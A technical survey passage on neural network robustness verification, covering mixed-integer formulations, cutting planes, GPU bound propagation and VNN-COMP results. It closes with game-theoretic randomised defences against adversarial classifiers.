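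Verifiers that rely on a relaxation alone underestimated robustness. On small networks with ordinary training, the best of them could prove robustness out to less than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The largest network in the study classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had 107,496 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than complete verifiers had handled before. When each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the verifier timed out on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of the images before any change, so these needed no verification. The verifier certified 22.40% of all the images as robust and found adversarial examples for another 4.36%.

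### Unstable units and running time

The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of verification time. Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable units in five MNIST networks, again allowing pixel changes of up to 0.1.

| Network | Trained on | ReLUs | Unstable, average per image | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Linear-programming bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
| Small convolutional | Linear-programming bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
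| Small convolutional | PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Two hidden layers | PGD attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer | Semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

(Training on bounds means minimising a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss, and semidefinite programs are a more general relative of linear programs.)

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on PGD attacks had more than four times as many unstable units and took almost 40 times as long to verify. The network with 500 ReLUs was the slowest because well over half of its units were unstable. Stable units add no cases to the search, so the large convolutional network was faster despite having almost 100 times as many units.

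Solving time depends on more than the number of unstable units. Even 121 unstable units would give more than 10^36 combinations of active and inactive states, far too many to try one by one, but for over 95% of the images the bounds were tight enough that the solver did not have to branch. Verification is also faster when the bounds rule out wrong labels early. On average, they eliminated more than six of the nine wrong labels for both networks trained on linear-programming bounds, but none for the network with 500 ReLUs. The CIFAR-10 network had about 1,900 unstable units, yet verification took only 15 seconds per image on average, partly because the network misclassified most of the images before any perturbation.

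### Training networks to be easier to verify

If unstable units slow down verification, training can try to reduce their number. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty to adversarial training for each ReLU:

−tanh(1 + ul),

where l and u are the unit's bounds from interval arithmetic. The product ul is negative for an unstable unit and positive for a stable one with nonzero bounds. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so a unit with bounds −2 and 1 has a penalty of about 0.76, and one with bounds 1 and 3 has a penalty close to −1. Training can follow the gradient of this penalty, whereas a plain count of unstable units has no useful gradient.

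Before adding the penalty, Xiao and colleagues made the networks sparser by encouraging small weights and then setting the smallest to zero. With adversarial training only, the verifier proved an MNIST network robust to pixel changes of up to 0.1 on 19% of the first 100 test images, with a limit of one hour per image. With sparser weights, it proved robustness on 89.13% of the full test set, with a limit of two minutes per image. Removing ReLUs that were almost always active or almost always inactive raised this to 91.58%.

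The stability penalty raised the figure again, to 94.33%, and cut the average solving time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds. For larger perturbations of the digits, the speed-up was smaller but at least fourfold, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty made verification 65 times faster than with no penalty but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

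On CIFAR-10, with colour changes again limited to 8, the penalty raised the share of images that the verifier could prove robust from 7.09% to 20.27%. But accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% on unaltered images and from 31.28% to 26.78% under PGD. The true share of robust images lies between the proved figure and the PGD figure, so it is between 20.27% and 26.78% with the penalty and between 7.09% and 31.28% without it. The penalty may therefore have made the network less robust, even though it made robustness easier to prove.

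## Generating cuts to verify larger networks, 2018 to 2026

Xiao and colleagues made verification faster by changing the network, which lost some accuracy as a result. Another approach keeps the network unchanged and tightens its relaxation with cuts, so the solver can discard more cases without branching. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues found the strongest possible cuts for a single ReLU and a fast way to choose among them. Later verifiers used cuts on graphics processors (GPUs), which can compute bounds for many cases at once.

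### Why big-M constraints are loose

The ReLU in the earlier example receives s = x1 + x2 − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the input (1, 0), s is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0. With z = 1/2, however, the big-M constraints y ≤ 0.5z and y ≤ s + 1.5(1 − z) allow an output of 0.25.

The big-M constraints are loose because they depend on the inputs only through s, which is −0.5 at both (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). Every linear relaxation must allow an output of 0.25 at (1/2, 1/2), because that input is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5, and a linear relaxation that contains two points also contains everything between them. The input (1, 0) is a corner of the square and doesn't lie between any other permitted inputs, so the tightest relaxation allows only 0 there, but the big-M constraints still allow 0.25.

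The error of the big-M relaxation can grow without limit as a unit gets more inputs. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs that can each range from −1 to 1, and half of them are 1 and the other half −1. The sum and the output are both 0, but the relaxation allows an output of n/2, which is 392 for a unit connected to all 784 pixels of a digit image.

An older remedy splits each input to a unit into two parts, one for when the unit is active and one for when it is inactive. This formulation is as tight as possible for a single unit, but it makes the program very large. A layer of 500 units with 784 inputs each needs 392,500 continuous variables, compared with 500 in the big-M version.

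### Choosing one cut out of 2ⁿ

Anderson and colleagues achieve the same tightness without the extra variables, at the price of an enormous number of inequalities. Let the unit receive Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, and let aᵢ and cᵢ be the smallest and largest values that the term wᵢxᵢ can take. Then for every subset I of the inputs, the output y satisfies

y ≤ Σ (wᵢxᵢ − aᵢ(1 − z)) + z(b + Σ cᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest.

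These inequalities never exclude a true output. If z = 0, the unit is inactive and y is 0, while the right side is a sum of nonnegative terms wᵢxᵢ − aᵢ. If z = 1, the right side is the unit's incoming sum with some of its terms replaced by their largest values, so it is at least y. The family includes the two big-M upper bounds, which come from putting every input in I and from putting none in.

A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, or about 10^236 for 784 inputs, so no solver could list them all. Constraint generation instead starts the master problem with only the big-M constraints, and after each solution an oracle searches for the most violated inequality of each unit.

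The oracle is simple because each input affects the right side separately. Input i contributes wᵢxᵢ − aᵢ(1 − z) if it is in I, and cᵢz if it is not. The most violated inequality has the smallest right side, so the oracle picks the smaller of the two numbers for each input. This takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

For the example unit, aᵢ is 0 and cᵢ is 1 for both inputs, and the fractional solution is x = (1, 0), y = 0.25 and z = 1/2. Input 1 would contribute 1 inside I and 1/2 outside, so the oracle leaves it out. Input 2 would contribute 0 inside and 1/2 outside, so the oracle puts it in. The resulting cut is

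y ≤ x2 − 0.5z.

The cut's right side is −0.25 at the fractional solution, below the output of 0.25, so this point violates the cut. Adding the cut to the big-M constraint y ≤ 0.5z gives 2y ≤ x2, or y ≤ 0.5x2, the inequality that removed the same point in the introductory example.

Cuts can also replace branching. The two-input network verified by hand earlier has outputs y1 = max{0, x1 + x2} and y2 = max{0, x1 − x2}, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The certificate requires y1 + y2 to be below 2.5. The big-M relaxation reached 3, for instance at the input (1, 0) with both binary variables at 3/4, and the solver had to branch on both units. At that solution, the oracle returns y1 ≤ 1 + x2 for the first unit and y2 ≤ 1 − x2 for the second. Adding these cuts gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which certifies the input without branching.

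Anderson and colleagues extend the method to units that output the largest of several values, where even the basic constants improve. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of x1 and x1 + x2, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The second value exceeds the first by at most 1, but the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues gets 2 because it subtracts the lowest possible x1 from the highest possible x1 + x2, as if x1 could differ between the two.

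### Solving times with and without the cuts

Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on two MNIST networks with 692 ReLUs each. Only one was trained with an l1 penalty on its weights. For each network, they posed 100 problems to determine whether changing pixels by up to 0.1 could make one randomly chosen wrong label outscore the correct one. They used the solver Gurobi on one processor thread with a 30-minute limit.

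| Formulation | Ordinary training, average time (s) | With l1 penalty, average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 | 9 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 435 |
| Separate copies of the inputs for each unit | 890 | 1,120 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 | 1,646 |

(The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to extreme times.)

Without cuts, Gurobi solved none of the problems for the first network. With its own cuts, it ran out of time on 79 of the 100, so its average of 1,233 seconds would have been higher without the time limit. Copying the inputs worked better than Gurobi's cuts on the first network but worse on the second, where the program's size apparently slowed the solver more than its tightness helped.

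The l1 penalty helped mainly by making more units stable. On average, 73% of the second network's ReLUs were stable, compared with 28% of the first's, which left about 190 binary variables instead of 500. With the new cuts, the solver then finished every problem in under two minutes. Both networks are small, however, and each problem covers only one of the nine wrong labels, so a full certificate takes up to nine runs.

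### Bounds without a linear-program solver

Even with good cuts, branch and bound has to solve a linear program for every case, with variables for every unit in the network. Most current verifiers avoid solving these programs by using bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed bound by working through the network one layer at a time.

In the two-input network, each ReLU receives a sum s between −2 and 2, so its output is at most (s + 2)/2. Substituting this line for each ReLU gives

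y1 + y2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The linear program also gives 3, but this calculation uses only multiplication and addition. In larger networks, the bound is usually a little weaker than the linear program's because the method chooses one line for each unit in advance. Verifiers therefore adjust the lines by gradient steps to improve the bound.

A GPU can run this calculation for a large batch of cases at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, report a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude over an off-the-shelf solver, especially on large networks. β-CROWN, one method that works this way, combines bound propagation with branching on ReLUs.

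Two groups were the first to use the cuts of Anderson and colleagues in faster verifiers. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, eliminated the binary variable from the inequalities, then used the fast selection rule both to add violated inequalities to a linear program and to choose better bounds during propagation. De Palma and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, solved the dual of the tightened relaxation on a GPU. The dual has a multiplier for every inequality, so they kept only a small active set of multipliers and enlarged it as needed.

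Both methods tighten each ReLU separately, but a network's relaxation can remain loose even when every unit's relaxation is as tight as possible. Suppose two units receive the same sum s, which lies between −1 and 1. Their outputs are always equal, but at s = 0 the relaxation allows each output to be anything from 0 to 0.5, so one can be 0.5 while the other is 0. Excluding this combination requires a constraint that involves both units, because each value is permissible for its unit alone.

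### Cuts from a MILP solver

General MILP solvers routinely derive constraints that connect many variables, and one technique they use is rounding. In the shopping example from the introduction, dividing the budget constraint 2x1 + 2x2 ≤ 3 by 2 gives x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. Since the buyer takes whole items, the sum is a whole number, so x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Solvers apply more elaborate versions of this step to combinations of constraints from anywhere in the program, so for a network, the derived constraints can connect units in different layers.

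Zhang and colleagues noticed that the best GPU verifiers timed out on some hard problems that a MILP solver could solve relatively quickly, sometimes without branching. They concluded that the verifiers lacked general cuts. Existing bound propagation couldn't use these cuts, partly because many of the solver's cuts involve binary variables, which bound propagation didn't have.

Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0. For any real input, the amount by which the cut's right side exceeds its left side is zero or more, so adding β times this amount to the objective still gives a valid upper bound. In the two-input network, using the same β between 0 and 1 for the cuts y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives

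y1 + y2 ≤ (1 − β)(y1 + y2) + 2β ≤ 3(1 − β) + 2β = 3 − β.

Setting β = 0 gives the old bound of 3, and β = 1 gives 2, which is exact. The verifier searches for good multipliers by taking gradient steps. A poor choice of β weakens the bound but never makes it wrong, so the search can stop at any time.

GCP-CROWN runs two processes in parallel. A MILP solver with its branching switched off runs on the CPU and only looks for cuts in the big-M program. Bound propagation and branch and bound run on the GPU and use the solver's cuts as they work through the cases. The solver doesn't need to verify the network itself, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often produced good cuts quickly for networks it could not verify.

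GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, averaging under five seconds each. On a harder successor, oval21, it verified twice as many problems as the 2021 winner of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers.

The weak point is the MILP solver, because larger networks produce larger programs. The solver returned no cuts within the time limit on the networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes.

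### Cuts from finished branches

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) presents BICCOS, a method that obtains cuts without a MILP solver. It derives them from branches the search has already finished.

Suppose the search has proved that there is no adversarial example for which units 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any adversarial example must then make at least one of them active, which is the linear constraint z1 + z3 ≥ 1. In general, if a finished branch fixed the units in a set P as active and those in a set N as inactive, the cut is

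Σ z (over P) − Σ z (over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of units in P. A real activation pattern violates the inequality only if it matches the finished branch exactly.

Unlike an ordinary cut, such a cut can remove genuine inputs along with fractional solutions, as long as the search has proved that the network labels them correctly. The verifier then bounds the worst score only over the part of the perturbation set that it hasn't yet proved safe, which is enough for a certificate.

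The basic cut is useless in the search that produced it. If the search first split on unit 1, every case in the other half has z1 = 1, which automatically satisfies z1 + z3 ≥ 1. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut. It ranks the branch's splits by how much each improved the bound, drops some of the least useful and recomputes the bound without them. If the proof still succeeds with only unit 3 fixed, the cut becomes z3 ≥ 1, which helps in the other half of the search.

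Two cuts can also combine to give a shorter one. For binary z1 and z2, z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z1 ≤ z2 together imply 2z1 ≤ 1, so z1 must be 0.

Shorter branches produce cuts with fewer terms, so BICCOS works through the search tree level by level instead of following one branch to the end. Before the main search, it can also grow several shallow trees that split on different units. A cut from one tree is valid in all of them and may finish a branch in another tree, which leads to further cuts. After a short time, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from all the trees.

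BICCOS uses an unusual oracle for constraint generation. It generates a constraint whenever a proof succeeds, without checking whether any remaining case violates it, whereas the oracle of Anderson and colleagues takes a fractional solution and returns a constraint that the solution violates. Some of BICCOS's cuts may therefore never help, and testing the shorter versions takes time that the verifier could have spent on branching.

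### How much cuts add

Zhou and colleagues compared β-CROWN, which branches without cuts, with GCP-CROWN and with BICCOS in an automatic mode that also uses a MILP solver's cuts on smaller networks. All three were versions of the same verifier and ran on the same hardware, which included an Nvidia H100 GPU. The time limit for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks was 200 seconds per image.

| Problems | Verified without cuts | With a MILP solver's cuts | With BICCOS | No adversarial example found |
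|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| oval21 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

(The last column is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove. It is blank for oval21 because Zhou and colleagues give two different figures.)

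Branching and fast bounds account for most of these proofs. Of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, the verifier proved 119 without cuts and 125 with BICCOS. For TinyImageNet, it proved 135 without cuts and 140 with BICCOS. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images that plain bound propagation could verify, so the table leaves out part of what GPU bounds contribute.

Cuts matter more on the hard problems that remain. For the MNIST network, the percentage of images verified was 5.5 points below the upper limit without cuts and one point below it with BICCOS. On oval21, which has only 30 problems, cuts raised the number solved from 20 to 26. But for CIFAR-100, 43 of the 200 problems still had neither a proof nor an adversarial example.

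The number of cases examined changed less consistently. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average per solved problem fell from about 64,000 without cuts to 29,000 with a MILP solver's cuts and 10,000 with BICCOS. On another, it rose from about 1,600 to 10,000. Each average covers only the problems that the method solved, and a better method also solves harder ones, so the average can rise even when the cuts shorten the search.

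The extra trees contributed little in these tests. Zhou and colleagues credit them with raising the CNN-B-Adv result to 54.5%, but in their breakdown the trees raised it only from 52.0% to 52.5%. The 54.5% result came from the automatic mode, which can also use a MILP solver's cuts. On CIFAR-100, adding the trees to basic BICCOS lowered the share verified by one percentage point.

### The 2025 competition

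VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on common problems every year since 2020. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS both became part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won in 2022 and 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier won again in 2025.

The 2025 rules let each team choose one of three equally priced cloud computers, two of which had a GPU. Whoever proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which could total at most six hours. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, with no bonus for speed, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

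Seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks, for a maximum score of 1,600. These were the top four:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987 | 926 | 946 |

Kaulen and colleagues see the best tools converging on bound propagation on GPUs combined with branch and bound. NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers that resembles BICCOS: when it rules out a combination of ReLU states, it records that combination as a logical clause to avoid trying it again. Zhou and colleagues argue that such clauses are weaker than cuts because they only block branches, while cuts can also tighten the bounds of cases that haven't yet split on the ReLUs involved. They add that the clauses would be easy to translate into cuts.

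PyRAT came third on a computer without a GPU, so a GPU is not essential. PyRAT encloses the possible values of each layer in zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope that is easy to pass through a network. On small problems, it splits the input ranges instead of the ReLUs.

The newest part of α,β-CROWN in 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that the verifier can already rule out and tightens the ranges of the units for what is left. Its developers report that it can more than halve both the problem size and the total running time on problems about the stability of neural controllers.

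Ben Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the seventh competition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

### The size of networks that can be verified

Verification has become much faster since the Reluplex study, in which some proofs about collision-avoidance networks took days and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition included 186 problems on the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

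These networks have only about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values, so the network's inclusion doesn't show that any tool can verify it against changes to a whole image.

Parameter counts are misleading for other benchmarks too. One includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of the weights are zero. A verifier can cover a two-dimensional input region with small pieces, which is impossible for an image with thousands of pixel values.

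The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are a better guide. They have 19 or more layers and take inputs of 3,072 and 9,408 values, respectively. The time limit is 100 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues report that they have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, whereas Zhou and colleagues report 14.4 to 31.6 million for the networks in their tests. By either count, complete verifiers now handle networks with millions of parameters on many images.

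Those results depend on favourable conditions, however. These networks were trained with bound propagation, which makes them easier to verify. In the comparison of cuts, the CIFAR-10 tests allow each colour value to change by only 2 on a scale of 255, a quarter of the usual limit for that data set. Larger changes make more units unstable and loosen the bounds.

How hard a network is to verify still depends more on its number of unstable units than on its number of parameters. Relusplitter, a 2025 benchmark, demonstrates this by making stable units unstable without changing what the network computes. It was designed to make old problems harder, because many had become too easy for modern verifiers.

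### Where MILP solvers remain competitive

On small networks with hard problems, a MILP solver can still find proofs that a GPU verifier misses. On the oval21 benchmark, GCP-CROWN solved 25 of the 30 problems with the MILP solver's cuts, while basic BICCOS solved 22 with only its own. The automatic mode, which can combine the two kinds of cuts, solved 26.

Current verifiers therefore use MILP solvers selectively. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can compute tight ranges for the units by bound propagation, then pass the whole problem to a solver as a mixed-integer program. This is essentially Tjeng and colleagues' approach with a faster way to compute the ranges. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi, but only for linear programs.

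Zhou and colleagues also tested their BICCOS cuts in a MILP solver without GPU bounds, and compared it with Venus2, a verifier built on such a solver. The solver with BICCOS cuts did better, even though Venus2 also split the problem into several stronger programs while their test used a single program. The cuts are therefore useful even without the speed of a GPU.

On the larger networks, running a MILP solver to generate cuts mostly uses time without helping verification. The solver found no cuts for CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, and GCP-CROWN solved one fewer TinyImageNet problem than the version without cuts. The results don't show exactly how large a network must be before solvers stop being useful.

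No single method is best on every small problem. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* finds that the leading verifiers mostly complement one another. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other did not. Running several verifiers, including a MILP solver, can therefore help someone who needs an answer about one small network.

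## Randomised defenders and several attackers, 2014 to 2026

The classifiers described so far always give the same input the same label, so a spammer who finds a disguise that works can keep using it. A defender can instead train several classifiers and pick one at random for each message. The attacker may know the probabilities but has to choose an input before the classifier is picked. Game theorists call these probabilities a mixed strategy. Randomising this way can help the defender, but for neural networks, researchers have worked out mixed strategies only over short lists of networks and attacks.

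### Randomising between two classifiers

A spammer who can't see a filter's weights can try to copy the filter. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that copying is easy whenever the defender's learning problem was easy. The spammer collects messages along with the filter's decisions and trains a classifier on them, using the defender's type of learning algorithm. The filter is one of the classifiers this algorithm could return, so a perfect fit exists, and with enough data the spammer can get as close to it as they like. However, the theorem only guarantees accuracy on ordinary messages, and the spammer needs the copy to be accurate on edited ones.

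Randomising makes the attacker's copy less accurate. If two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of messages and the defender uses the first with probability p, the best copy has an error rate of Δ × min{p, 1 − p}. This is 5% if the classifiers disagree on 10% of messages and the defender chooses between them with equal probability. Vorobeychik and Li tested this on Enron email by splitting the words into two groups and training one classifier on each. Randomising did make copying less accurate, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew because the two classifiers became more alike.

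In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker crafts an input that fools one of the two classifiers. It also fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. If the attacker targets the first classifier, the attack succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ,

and if they target the second, with probability 1 − pΔ. The defender's best choice is p = 1/2, however accurate the two classifiers are, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

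The gain is small because two classifiers with error rates of 2% and 3% can disagree on at most 5% of messages, so the attack still succeeds at least 97.5% of the time. More accurate classifiers give less protection because they agree more often. Vorobeychik and Li take this result as a sign of how limited a model of purely targeted attacks is, not as a reason to use bad classifiers.

The 1 − Δ is also a rough guess, because it treats a crafted input like an ordinary message. An input that barely gets past one classifier might fail against the other much more often. But an attacker who finds an input that fools both classifiers succeeds every time, whatever p is. Vorobeychik and Li mention this case, then assume the attacker works on one classifier at a time.

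For indiscriminate attacks, they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If an attack spoils a fixed share f of messages whichever classifier is in use, and the classifiers' ordinary error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, the total error is

f + (1 − f)(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂).

The defender cannot then do better than always using the more accurate classifier. Randomising helps only in special cases, for instance if it leads the attacker to target a classifier that is much harder to attack. Vorobeychik and Li suggest that most spam is closer to the indiscriminate model and spear phishing to the targeted one.

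A defender with only one classifier can still randomise its threshold. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* points out that a fixed threshold lets a rational attacker stay just below it, and finds that randomising lowers the detector's expected cost.

### Randomised decisions as a linear program

Randomising can also make the defender's optimisation problem easier. SMA needs binary variables to record which attacks get through the filter. If the defender instead stops message x with probability q(x), the attacker's expected gain from sending x is linear in q(x), and these binary variables are no longer needed.

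*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2015) builds on this, using learning only to infer what attackers prefer. A separate linear program then determines what to do about each message, subject to operational constraints such as a limit on how many messages staff can inspect.

To see how constraint generation solves such a program, suppose a spammer's ideal message is worth 1 to them if it arrives and a disguised version is worth 0.5. Staff can inspect only one of the two, so the inspection probabilities q₁ and q₂ sum to at most 1. The defender minimises the spammer's best expected gain u, subject to u ≥ 1 − q₁ and u ≥ 0.5(1 − q₂).

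The master problem starts with only the constraint for the ideal message. Its solution is to inspect that message every time, which gives u = 0. The oracle then finds the disguised version, which gains the spammer 0.5, and adds the second constraint. The new solution is q₁ = 2/3 and q₂ = 1/3. Both messages now gain the spammer 1/3, so the loop stops. Without randomising, the defender could not keep the spammer's gain below 0.5.

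The full program has a variable for every possible message, which is more than a billion for 30 words. Li and Vorobeychik therefore write q as a weighted sum of a few parity functions. A parity function is 1 if a message contains an even number of the words in some chosen set, and −1 for an odd number. An exact description of q could take 2ⁿ of them for n words, so a short sum is usually an approximation. Constraint generation then supplies the attacks, using the attacker's best response as the oracle. Li and Vorobeychik describe the resulting decisions as near-optimal and report that extensive experiments support the method.

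The example is zero-sum, but a linear program can also solve some games that are not. In the game studied in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), each player's best responses are the same as in a related zero-sum game, so a linear program gives the defender's equilibrium strategy.

### A randomised attack on several networks

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, let the attacker, rather than the defender, randomise against a set of ReLU networks. Suppose moving an image one way fools only network A, and moving it the other way fools only network B. Either attack alone fails against one of the networks, but an attacker who chooses between them by tossing a coin fools each network half the time.

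The value of a randomised attack is the expected error rate, averaged over a set of images, of the network that does best against it. Gross and colleagues call the networks robust at a threshold α if every randomised attack of limited size has a value below α. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games then implies that the defender can pick a network at random, with probabilities that keep the expected error below α against any such attack.

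Deciding whether one attack can fool every network in a set is NP-hard, as it is for a single network. To show this, Gross and colleagues reduce from the problem of deciding whether an input within given bounds can produce outputs within given bounds. They turn each bound into a network that errs exactly when the bound holds, so an attack that fools all of these networks is an input that satisfies all the bounds.

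Their program must fix in advance the number of attacks the attacker may mix. An attack here is a list of changes, one for each image, and only the number of images each network then gets wrong matters. Two attacks with the same counts can be merged, so (|X| + 1)^|C| attacks are always enough for |X| images and |C| networks, which is 125 for four images and three networks. In fact, three attacks are enough in that case, because the attacker's best probabilities solve a linear program that has an optimal solution with at most one attack per network.

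The MILP has variables for the changes to each image and the probability of each attack, and binary variables that indicate which networks err. It uses big-M inequalities, much like those in SMA, to multiply probabilities by binary variables. Gross and colleagues compared it with an encoding for Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic. With a two-hour limit, Gurobi solved 13 of the 14 problems in the main comparison, while Z3 solved four and never proved robustness.

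These problems were small. They involved two or three networks, each with two classes and up to about six layers, and two or four images shrunk to between 6 × 6 and 10 × 10 pixels.

The proofs of robustness are also weaker than they sound. All but one in the main results used a threshold of 1, which rules out only an attack that fools every network on every image. The exception used a threshold of 0.9 but allowed the attacker only two attacks against three networks. If three of the four images have a change that fools all three networks, and each change to the fourth fools at most two, then two attacks can reach a value of at most 0.875, but three can reach 0.917. Failing to find two attacks that reach 0.9 therefore doesn't prove robustness at that threshold.

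In the tests where attacks succeeded, targeting all three networks together worked best. When Gross and colleagues chose at random among the best attacks on each separate network, the value was 0.33. The best of those attacks used alone reached between 0.25 and 0.75, while the MILP that optimised against all three networks reached 1 every time. But Gross and colleagues prove that a value of 1 means a single fixed attack fools every network on every image, so the attacker had no need to randomise. The tests also leave a wide gap between the proofs of robustness, which allowed a total change of at most 0.1 over all pixels, and the successful attacks, which allowed at least 50.

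### An equilibrium that nobody can compute

There are theorems about equilibria for networks of realistic size, but no way to find the equilibria. Gao, Liu and Yu's *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists for networks of a given depth and width. Because the parameters and perturbations are bounded, the worst-case loss is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, so some choice of parameters minimises it.

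The proof does not show how to find those parameters. Adversarial training is meant to reach the same minimum but may not. The theorem also gives no way to test whether a trained network is the equilibrium, or to bound its distance from the equilibrium.

Gao and colleagues also claim that, if training uses the margin loss, the equilibrium network has the highest possible adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs labelled correctly under every allowed perturbation. The margin loss is the highest score for a wrong label minus the score for the correct one, so it is negative when the network labels the input correctly. The proof has a gap, because minimising the average margin loss does not necessarily minimise the number of errors. Suppose one network has worst-case losses of −10 and 1 on two inputs, and another has −1 on both. The first has the lower average, −4.5 against −1, but only the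 second labels both inputs correctly under attack.

They trained two small CIFAR-10 networks with this loss and treated the resulting adversarial accuracies, 29.0% and 40.1%, as the maximum each network could reach. The experiment does not rule out parameters that would do better.

Their comparison of different orders of play is more useful here. The following table shows one of their examples, with the losses shifted so that none is negative.

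| Defender's loss | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 |

A defender who commits to one network loses 1, because each network has an attack that defeats it. Using network A two thirds of the time and network B one third of the time lowers the expected loss to 2/3 against either attack. Gao and colleagues conclude that mixed strategies are more powerful than single networks of a fixed size, and say future research should aim to develop practical methods for using them.

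### Attackers of unknown type

Quadri (2024), in *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers*, tried such a method on image-classifying networks. In a Bayesian game, a player knows how likely each type of opponent is but not which type they face (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019, *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*). In Quadri's game, the attacker is either weak or strong, depending on a setting k that controls the strength of PGD. The defender has two versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and one retrained on attacked images, and chooses how often to use each.

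Each attacker has two strategies. Let A(D) be the chosen network's accuracy on the original images and A(D′) its accuracy on the attacked ones. The attacker's payoffs are

- selective strategy: 1 − A(D′)
- universal strategy: 2 − A(D) − A(D′)

The defender's payoff is accuracy. A mixed-integer program, taken from earlier work on security games, maximises its expected value over the attacker types. If qᵢ is the probability of using network i, Rᵢⱼ is the payoff of attack strategy j against it, and xⱼ is 1 when the attacker picks strategy j, the best-response constraint for each type is

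0 ≤ r − Σᵢ Rᵢⱼqᵢ ≤ (1 − xⱼ)M.

The left inequality makes r at least as large as the payoff of every strategy, and the right one makes the chosen strategy achieve r. The products of q and x become new variables, as in SMA. Two types with two strategies each require only four binary variables.

Quadri tested four network designs on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracies for one of the two pairs of attackers.

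| Network | Ordinary, original images | Ordinary, weak attack | Ordinary, strong attack | Retrained, original images | Mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 94.24% | 53.41% | 14.38% | 17–18% | 38.05–43.81% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.88% | 52.31% | 21.72% | 11% | 43.29–46.39% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 93.63% | 53.76% | 15.14% | 20–21% | 39.20–43.08% |
| ResNet-56 | 94.46% | 54.06% | 22.93% | 32% | 45.84–48.69% |

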